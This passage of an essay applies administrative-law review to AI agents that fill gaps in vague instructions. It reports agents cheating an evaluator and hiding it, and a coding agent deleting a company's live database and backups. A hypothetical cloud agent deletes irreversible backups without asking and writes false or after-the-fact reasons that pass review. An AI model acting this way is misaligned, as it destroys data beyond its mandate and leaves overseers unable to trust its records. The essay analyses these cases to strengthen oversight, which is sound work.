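He tested the differences on invented records. His own original format accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were blank. Stricter checks caught the blanks, but they passed a record of a vote on how to label an item in a dataset, which he had changed to say that the reviewers agreed when one had dissented. They also passed a truthful record of a mistake. A system had flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule for changes made after enrolment began, although the evidence in the record showed that the trial had not yet started. A careful reader could catch the system's mistake by applying the rule to the evidence, but would need the original votes from another source to catch the false vote record.

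A firm that requires its agents to fill in a form can automatically detect missing answers, but not false ones. Pressure to complete the form may even produce false answers. One platform admitted in its statement that staff did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that they could upload the statement.

### Records that the decision-maker keeps

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies record important decisions before acting on them. Each record would name the person responsible, list who had objected, and state whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Someone would also be named as responsible for the standing instructions that agents carry out. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. They argue that naming someone achieves little unless a bad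 decision can lead to a correction or a penalty. The proposal is untested, but it would let someone other than the decision-maker compare the record with what happened.

An outside check matters for agents too. According to a report by a scientific panel set up under the UN, cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents in OpenAI's internal tests in 2026 cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Hiding cheating is not the same as falsifying a log, but it is a good reason not to let an agent keep the only record of its work. Even an honest-looking log cannot prove that its author left nothing out. Brandes reports that Zhao and colleagues showed this formally in 2026 for claims about AI agents. The same problem arises among people, as in the Chappidi survey's account of employees who changed data for an audit and then changed it back.

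Zhang built a system that keeps the log in a separate program the agent cannot alter. Every action the agent takes through this program gets a numbered entry with its time, type, target and details. The program combines digital fingerprints of all the entries into one, so anyone who has kept an earlier copy of the combined fingerprint can detect later changes. The main weakness is that a person with full control of the computer could stop the program and rebuild the log from scratch. Zhang suggests that special hardware and fingerprints stored elsewhere could prevent this, but has not added them.

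The log has no dedicated field for reasons, but a firm could make the agent submit a reason as a separate action before each deletion. The log would then prove that the agent wrote the reason first, which would rule out an explanation invented after someone complained. To check whether the reason was the real one, the firm would still have to rerun the decision with the facts changed.

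## Judging an AI agent's gap-filling by administrative law's standards

Even if a log proves that an AI agent wrote down its reason before it acted, someone still has to decide whether the reason was good enough. Courts have developed ways to decide this for government agencies, and some legal scholars think similar methods could work for AI.

### The proposal

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that Congress and the courts supervise agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose partly by checking procedure. A judge who cannot tell whether an ozone limit is right can still check whether the EPA gave reasons and considered the evidence. People who do not understand why an AI system made a choice could likewise require it to give its true reasons and follow a set process. Caputo thinks such checks might work better on AI than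 on officials, because researchers can monitor a model's written reasoning and study its internals.

Caputo is writing specifically about using AI to help govern AI. For example, an AI system might propose how capable a new model must be before its developer runs a full safety evaluation. The system would need clear guidance, and an accountable person might still accept or reject the proposal. A system might also divide up a company's budget for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), explaining its choices and getting human approval for large shifts. Caputo would let the public comment on governance decisions, and he suggests leaving some, such as rules for autonomous military AI, to people or to AI under close human instruction. He calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law often fits AI's problems badly.

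Kolt deals with more ordinary tasks. Under the private law of agency, the principal and agent continually work out the agent's authority between them, and the agent must prove that it disclosed enough. The agent has to disclose what it knows or should know, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI system "knows". Kolt also doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

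Caputo hopes procedure can make up for our poor understanding of the models, while Kolt worries that this lack of understanding will weaken the procedure itself. Who is right probably depends on what the procedure has to establish. A reviewer who doesn't understand the model at all can still find out which files an agent read, but will have a harder time finding out which of those files changed its choice.

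### Who plays which part

Each part of the administrative system has a rough counterpart when a firm uses an AI agent, but several are usually missing:

| Administrative law | AI agent | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The person or firm that gives the instruction | Present, and often able to clarify it quickly |
| Agency | The agent | Present |
| Commenters | Anyone the action would affect | Missing, unless the agent announces its plan and waits |
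| Administrative record | The instruction, the material the agent read, its log and its stated reasons | Partly present, because a log may contain no reasons |
| Court | A reviewer independent of both the agent and the principal | Usually missing |
| Remand | Undoing the action and deciding again | Available only if someone can undo the action |

Courts, rather than Congress, judge whether the EPA's reasons are adequate. The cloud example has no equivalent of a court, so the manager who wrote the vague instruction would also judge the result, and might be pleased with the $10,000 saving until a disk failed.

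A remand also works differently for an AI agent than for an agency. An agency keeps its staff and files, so it can explain its original reasons more fully, as the Supreme Court allowed in the immigration case. If a manager asks an AI agent a week later why it deleted the disk copies, she may be starting a new run of the model that has only the old log. Its answer would be a reconstruction, so the reviewer has to rely mainly on what the agent wrote at the time.

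A different problem for the analogy is that the manager, who stands in for the legislature, is much easier to consult. Congress leaves gaps partly because its members cannot agree, and an agency that wants a gap closed may wait years for a new statute. That difficulty is part of the case for letting agencies fill gaps. It doesn't apply to the cloud agent, whose manager could have answered the question about disk copies in a minute.

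### A record for the disk copies

The manager had told the agent to cut a $50,000 monthly bill by $10,000 "without hurting the service". Before deleting the copies, the agent should have written something like this:

> - Progress: smaller servers have saved $6,000 of the $10,000.
> - Gap: the instruction does not specify whether old disk copies are part of the service.
> - Choice: treat the copies as outside the service and delete them, saving $4,000.
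> - Basis: customers never use the copies, and the access log shows that nobody has opened one for a year.
> - Rejected: keeping the copies, because the bill would fall by only 12%.
> - Rejected: asking the manager, because waiting would delay the saving.
> - Reversible: no.

This is an honest record of a poor decision. By identifying the gap, it answers the one of Brandes's ten questions that is hardest for an agent, and a reviewer can test it against the four *State Farm* grounds.

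Under the first ground, the agent must not rely on factors its principal did not intend it to consider. The manager clearly wanted it to consider cost. She had set no deadline, so a reviewer might object to the weight it gave to delay, but most managers would expect an agent to care a little about finishing. The third ground applies if the explanation runs counter to the evidence. The access log shows that nobody opened the copies. This only weakly supports deleting them, since people open backups only after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't contradict the explanation. The fourth ground applies if the decision is too implausible to be a difference of opinion, which is hardly the case here, since firms routinely delete old backups.

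The agent's mistake falls under the second ground, because the agent entirely failed to consider whether the firm had any other backups. If it deleted the only copies, the firm could lose its customers' data the next time a disk failed. The agent also never considered moving the copies to cheaper storage, but a reviewer should be more forgiving about that, since *State Farm* does not require an agency to discuss every conceivable alternative.

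However, a reviewer has to know what is missing. The record contains nothing about other backups, and a manager who does not know why engineers keep disk copies would see nothing wrong with that. An engineer would probably spot the omission at once, much as Ralph Striker spotted the sampling errors in the EPA's cement tests. The record does help a nontechnical reader in one way, because it lists the deletion as irreversible just below a refusal to ask. At $4,000 a month, a day's delay would have cost about $133.

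The reviewer must also see the record before the agent deletes the copies, because a remand achieves little afterward. If she sends the decision back in time, the agent can look for other backups. If it finds some, it can delete the copies with a better explanation. If it finds none, it can keep them or ask.

Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describes how a coding agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that it assumed belonged only to a test environment. The volume actually held the company's live database and recent backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. The newest usable backup was three months old.

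When the founder asked the agent to explain, it said that it had guessed, had not checked whether the live system used the volume, and had not read the cloud provider's documentation. These details come mainly from the founder's posts. If they are accurate, the explanation covered exactly what a reviewer would have needed to know, but the agent gave it only after the deletion.

### A false record that passes

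Now suppose the cloud agent had kept the same summary of the task and the gap, but had written this about its choice:

> - Choice: delete the old copies, saving $4,000.
> - Basis: the firm's separate backup service holds a complete copy of every disk from last night, so the old copies are duplicates.
> - Rejected: keeping the copies, because they add cost without adding protection.
> - Rejected: asking the manager, because the firm could restore any disk from the other backups.

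This record passes on all four grounds. The agent relied on cost and safety, discussed other backups, gave an explanation that fits the evidence it described, and reached a sensible conclusion. But suppose the agent never looked at the backup service, and no such copies exist. The record would still be better than the honest one by every test a reader can apply to the text alone.

Agencies could exploit the same weakness. Jack Jones and Burçin Ünel argue that if a rule looks well reasoned on its face, a court probably won't examine how the agency used AI to produce it unless something outside the rule raises suspicion. *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, the closing post of a Notice & Comment series on AI and the APA, summarises their argument.

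A firm can catch this lie by comparing the record with the log, which would contain no visit to the backup service. That amounts to applying the third ground to all the evidence instead of only the evidence the agent mentioned. The comparison takes so little computation that software can do it every time.

A small change to the example defeats that check as well. Suppose the backup service does hold copies of every disk, but the agent looked them up only after deciding to delete the disk copies because they were next on its list of costs. Every fact in the record is now true and can be confirmed from the log, but the label "Basis" is false because the duplicates were not why the agent chose deletion. The firm could test this by rerunning the task without the other backups. If the agent still deleted the copies, the firm would know not to trust its reasons next time.

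The manager was less clearly wronged in this second version. The copies were duplicates, and Justice Thomas would say that an adequate stated reason is enough. The harm comes later, if the manager reads the record, concludes that the agent always checks for other backups, and gives it more freedom.

### Whether a reason needs a reasoner

Calling the record false assumes that an agent has a real reason it could have given. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, questions whether a machine can give a reason in the sense that law requires. His main example is a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI tool draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits. The tool would work from hearing transcripts and documents, and was supposed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would check and sign each draft. Pasquale fears that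 busy referees would sign whatever the tool produced.

Pasquale relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a development on land that some First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider what people had submitted, but he had read only a summary of key submissions. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to the submissions. Pasquale thinks an official who signs an AI's reasons without thinking the case through has not done his job, even if the reasons are good. Pasquale makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as issuing a fishing licence, as long as the applicant can appeal to a person.

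Part of his argument is that generative AI predicts words and has no felt experience of what losing a benefit would mean to the applicant. People disagree about how well this describes current models, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer. A claimant may reasonably want a decision from someone who could imagine being in her position, while the manager of a cloud account has no comparable claim to empathy in decisions about disk copies.

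The part of the worry that concerns commitment does apply to the cloud agent. If Schauer is right, giving a reason protects people because it binds the giver in later cases. But an agent may start next month's task with no memory of this month's reasons, in which case they won't restrain it.

The firm can supply the memory by storing the agent's records, making the agent read the relevant ones before it fills a similar gap, and requiring it to point out any departure from them. If an engineer overruled the deletion of disk copies, her ruling would become part of the instructions for every later run. The reasons could then bind the agent whether or not it has a mind. But someone at the firm would still have to read the earlier reasons and adopt them as the firm's policy, or the agent would keep repeating its own mistakes. A narrower form of Pasquale's objection therefore still holds. A reason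 needs a person or organisation that accepts it and will answer for it, and signing it without thinking about it is not enough.

### Agencies that let AI write their reasons

The same issue arises when an agency has software write the explanation for a rule. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, discuss a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment, or just under two hours for 700,000 comments.

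Ascher and Lewis think the usual faults of language models match the *State Farm* grounds quite closely. A model that loses track of a long administrative record may overlook an important problem or contradict the evidence. One that agrees too readily with its user may downplay a consideration that Congress wanted the agency to weigh. An agency that leaves its reasoning to such a model is therefore more likely to lose in court on the quality of the rule alone.

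They also argue that the law requires some human involvement no matter how good the text is. Courts already make agencies explain and defend the mathematical models they use, so an agency that relies on a language model should have to explain how it chose the model, prompted it and checked the results. The APA also lets an agency adopt a rule only "after consideration" of the comments. The D.C. Circuit has warned that an agency may breach this duty if the decision-maker relies on badly skewed staff summaries, and a model's summaries could be just as skewed.

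This reading of the APA is plausible but untested. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and accept that agencies may never hand over as much as the DOGE plan envisaged. In the same series, Bridget Dooling goes further, arguing that AI-drafted justifications for rules cannot be lawful. According to Notice & Comment, Adam Crews warns that a challenger who used *Portland Cement* to make an agency disclose its use of AI might instead prompt today's judges to overturn that decision, because the duty to disclose data is hard to find in the statute's text.

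Jones and Ünel's point also shows a limit of such duties. The duty to think is much harder to enforce than the duty to explain, because a court that looks only at the finished rule and the administrative record may never learn that a person spent 12 minutes on the rule.

### Reasons that take no effort

In Stephenson's signalling model, a judge learns something from an explanation because only an agency that cares about its policy will make the effort to write one. An AI agent can write a page of reasons with almost no effort, whether or not it chose carefully, so the existence of the page is not evidence of care.

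Federal judge McMahon (2026) faced this problem in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a ruling on the cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. DOGE staff wanted to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion, and had used ChatGPT to identify them. According to Raw Story's *DOGE's ChatGPT-driven mass grant purge deemed illegal in scathing order*, the chatbot had only brief spreadsheet descriptions of the grants. McMahon suspected that it had inferred from the staff's repeated requests what they were looking for, and had supplied "rationales" to satisfy them.

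McMahon decided the case on free speech, equal protection, and DOGE's lack of any statutory power over the grants, not on the grantees' argument that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious. The ruling therefore does not establish that machine-written reasons are legally inadequate. Her remarks still describe what can happen when someone asks a model to justify a result. Officials have long been able to ask their lawyers for such justifications, but a lawyer takes longer and may object.

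A firm can respond by giving no credit for the explanation itself and asking for evidence that would be hard to obtain if the explanation were false. For the disk copies, the firm could require the agent to rebuild one disk from another backup before deleting anything, with the backup system, not the agent, recording whether this had worked. If no other backup existed, the agent would fail the test however well it explained itself. Such tests can check facts, but they can't settle whether a 12% saving would have been good enough.

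### Too many records to read

Records that are easy to produce also accumulate. Suppose a firm's agents fill 400 gaps a month and each record takes three minutes to read. Reading them all would take someone 20 hours a month, and she would probably begin to skim. If she instead read 40 at random, and 20 of the 400 were seriously flawed, she could expect to find two of the flawed ones and miss the other 18, though the sample would give her a rough idea of how often the agents went wrong.

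Other AI systems could read every record and pass the doubtful ones to a person. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) makes this proposal among others, and points out that most routine government decisions would otherwise get no review. The reviewing system would need to draw on a different source of information than the agent it checks. If both assume that unused copies are waste, the reviewer will not flag their deletion.

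People who review an AI's recommendations may also approve too many. Caputo suggests tracking how quickly reviewers work and how often they disagree with the AI. A reviewer who approves recommendations faster than anyone could read them, or never rejects one, is probably not evaluating them. For the most serious decisions, he would require reviewers to write their own reasons.

The firm can also reduce how many records people need to read. Shrinking an idle server is easy to reverse, so reviewing a monthly sample of those decisions may be enough. Deletions are rarer and permanent, so a person could read the record for each one before it happens.

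### Who suffers if the agent is wrong

NHTSA's officials had to redo their work after *State Farm*, with their failure on public record, whereas an AI agent loses nothing when someone overturns its decision. In the experiments on accountability, people often thought harder when they expected to justify themselves to someone, but those experiments relied on the participants caring what that person thought, so they are no reason to expect the same effect in a model.

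The people who chose to use the agent can still face consequences. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes the judge's finding in the humanities ruling that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and did not excuse unconstitutional conduct. A firm that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to check the records and restrict what the agent may do.

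It can be hard to say who should pay, however. PocketOS had given the agent access to its systems, one firm had built the coding tool, another had made the model, and a third ran the cloud service. PocketOS's founder mostly blamed the surrounding systems, especially the cloud service, which let a single command erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. Each company could plausibly blame another. A decision record would help establish what the agent assumed, but not which company should have prevented it from acting on that assumption.

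PocketOS's customers also suffered. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that they lost reservations and that some could not find records for people who had come to collect rental cars. None of these people had given the agent its task or had any chance to object. Under notice and comment, the rental firms could at least have written to say that they depended on the data.

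One reply is that a human engineer at PocketOS would not have consulted them either. Private firms make decisions that affect their customers every day, and answer for those decisions mainly through contracts, reputation and the general law. On this view, a firm's use of AI gives outsiders no new right to a hearing. This seems right for most business decisions, but not where the firm or agency would have owed people a hearing anyway, as with unemployment benefits. In those cases, a record written only for the principal gives no explanation to the person with the best claim to one.

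The agent could stop short of a full hearing and announce its plan to the people most likely to know of a problem. For the disk copies, it might post a notice to the firm's engineers and wait two days. The delay would cost about $267 in savings. The firm's customers would still have no say, but an engineer who has to restore their data has some reason to speak up for them.

### Auditing the system instead

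Caputo's two papers take different views of explanations. In 2025 he suggested that AI systems should give reasons much as agencies do. In *Fourth Settlement*, he argues that if courts make agencies explain each AI-assisted decision, the agencies will invent explanations afterwards. A convincing explanation wouldn't show that the system works, because it shows only that the agency can describe the output well.

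Caputo would have courts examine whether an agency had properly tested its AI systems. The agency would compile a "Model and System Dossier" for each system it relied on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would cover the system's purpose and data, its measured performance, including any differences between groups of people, the agency's attempts to make it fail, and the officials responsible for it. If an independent party verified that the agency had met set auditing standards, courts would presume that the technical parts of its decisions were reasonable. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed.

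The auditors would include units inside each agency, outside bodies such as the GAO, and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact. Caputo wants several kinds of auditor because internal ones may share the blind spots of the people they audit.

A dossier would go out of date when the agency changed the model. So Caputo proposes that a "material" change, meaning one that significantly alters the outcomes, the reasoning or the people affected, should require a public notice and an updated dossier. Suppose a firm applied this rule to its cloud agent. The old model stopped for confirmation in 40 of 100 test cases where it was unclear whether to delete something, and the new one stops in ten. Both save the same amount of money. The firm hasn't changed its instructions, but the agent now has much more discretion in practice.

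Unlike a decision record, an audit of the cloud agent would let the firm learn about the problem before losing any real data, without having to believe anything the agent wrote. The firm could set up 200 imitation accounts, make the old disk copies the only backups in half of them, and count how often the agent deleted the copies.

An audit is less useful to someone the system has already decided against. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 2% of eligible claimants and the auditors consider this acceptable. A woman among that 2% needs to know why the system refused her, and she cannot learn that from the error rate. Caputo accepts this, and would also require AI systems to give each claimant an explanation citing evidence that someone can check. He would have auditors test whether the stated factors really drive decisions in similar cases.

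Broad mandates raise a deeper problem, because auditors can count errors only if someone has decided what counts as an error. In the imitation accounts, deleting the only backup is plainly a mistake. But if other backups exist and the engineers would just prefer to keep the old copies too, the auditors have to decide whether deleting them hurts "the service", and whoever writes the marking scheme fills that gap in the mandate. Caputo recognises a version of this risk, which he calls "value laundering", and would make agencies state how they chose such weights and trade-offs. That would make the choice visible, but it would not show that the auditors or the agency had the right to make it.

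The cost of auditing is also uncertain. Caputo expects agencies to reuse each audit across many decisions, which would make oversight cheaper relative to the work it covers. But he acknowledges that if auditing costs rise in step with the complexity of the systems, his dossier will become one more layer of paperwork.

### Which gaps a record can cover

A decision record is most convincing as a source of legitimacy when the principal clearly delegated the choice and can correct it afterwards. The manager who asked for a smaller bill must have expected the agent to decide which idle servers to shrink first. If it shrinks the wrong one, an engineer can restore the old size in minutes, and the agent's stated reason will help her see what it misunderstood. Nobody outside the firm is likely to notice, so a record and an occasional check seem sufficient.

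The agent should ask first when nobody can undo the action, or when the answer depends on a preference that the principal could easily state. Waiting often costs little by comparison. If losing its only backups would cost the firm $500,000, a two-day wait costing $267 would be worthwhile even if it prevented such a loss only once in about 1,900 deletions. But the agent should not ask about every server, because a mistake about one might cost only a few dollars, less than the manager's time.

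An agent can ask about a gap only if it notices it, and the experiments suggest that agents often overlook unclear limits when they have a clear goal. So the firm needs a narrower mandate when a gap is both predictable and dangerous, when the same question keeps coming up, when mistakes would harm outsiders, or when the people giving the instruction disagree. If the finance office and the engineers want different numbers of disk copies, the agent cannot settle their dispute by explaining its choice well, and the manager's answer might not settle it either.

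A firm can enforce a narrow mandate more directly than Congress can. A statute forbids an agency to exceed its powers, but officials can still do so until a court stops them. Software permissions can make the forbidden action impossible. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the PocketOS agent used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but in practice gave it wide powers. The agent's written safety rules did not stop it. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel on the same gap in human relationships, where someone with a delegated power is able to use it for more purposes than he is allowed to.

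If the firm had not let the cloud agent delete disk copies, the agent would have stopped at $6,000 and reported that it could find no other savings of that size. The finance office and the engineers would then have had to decide how many copies to keep.
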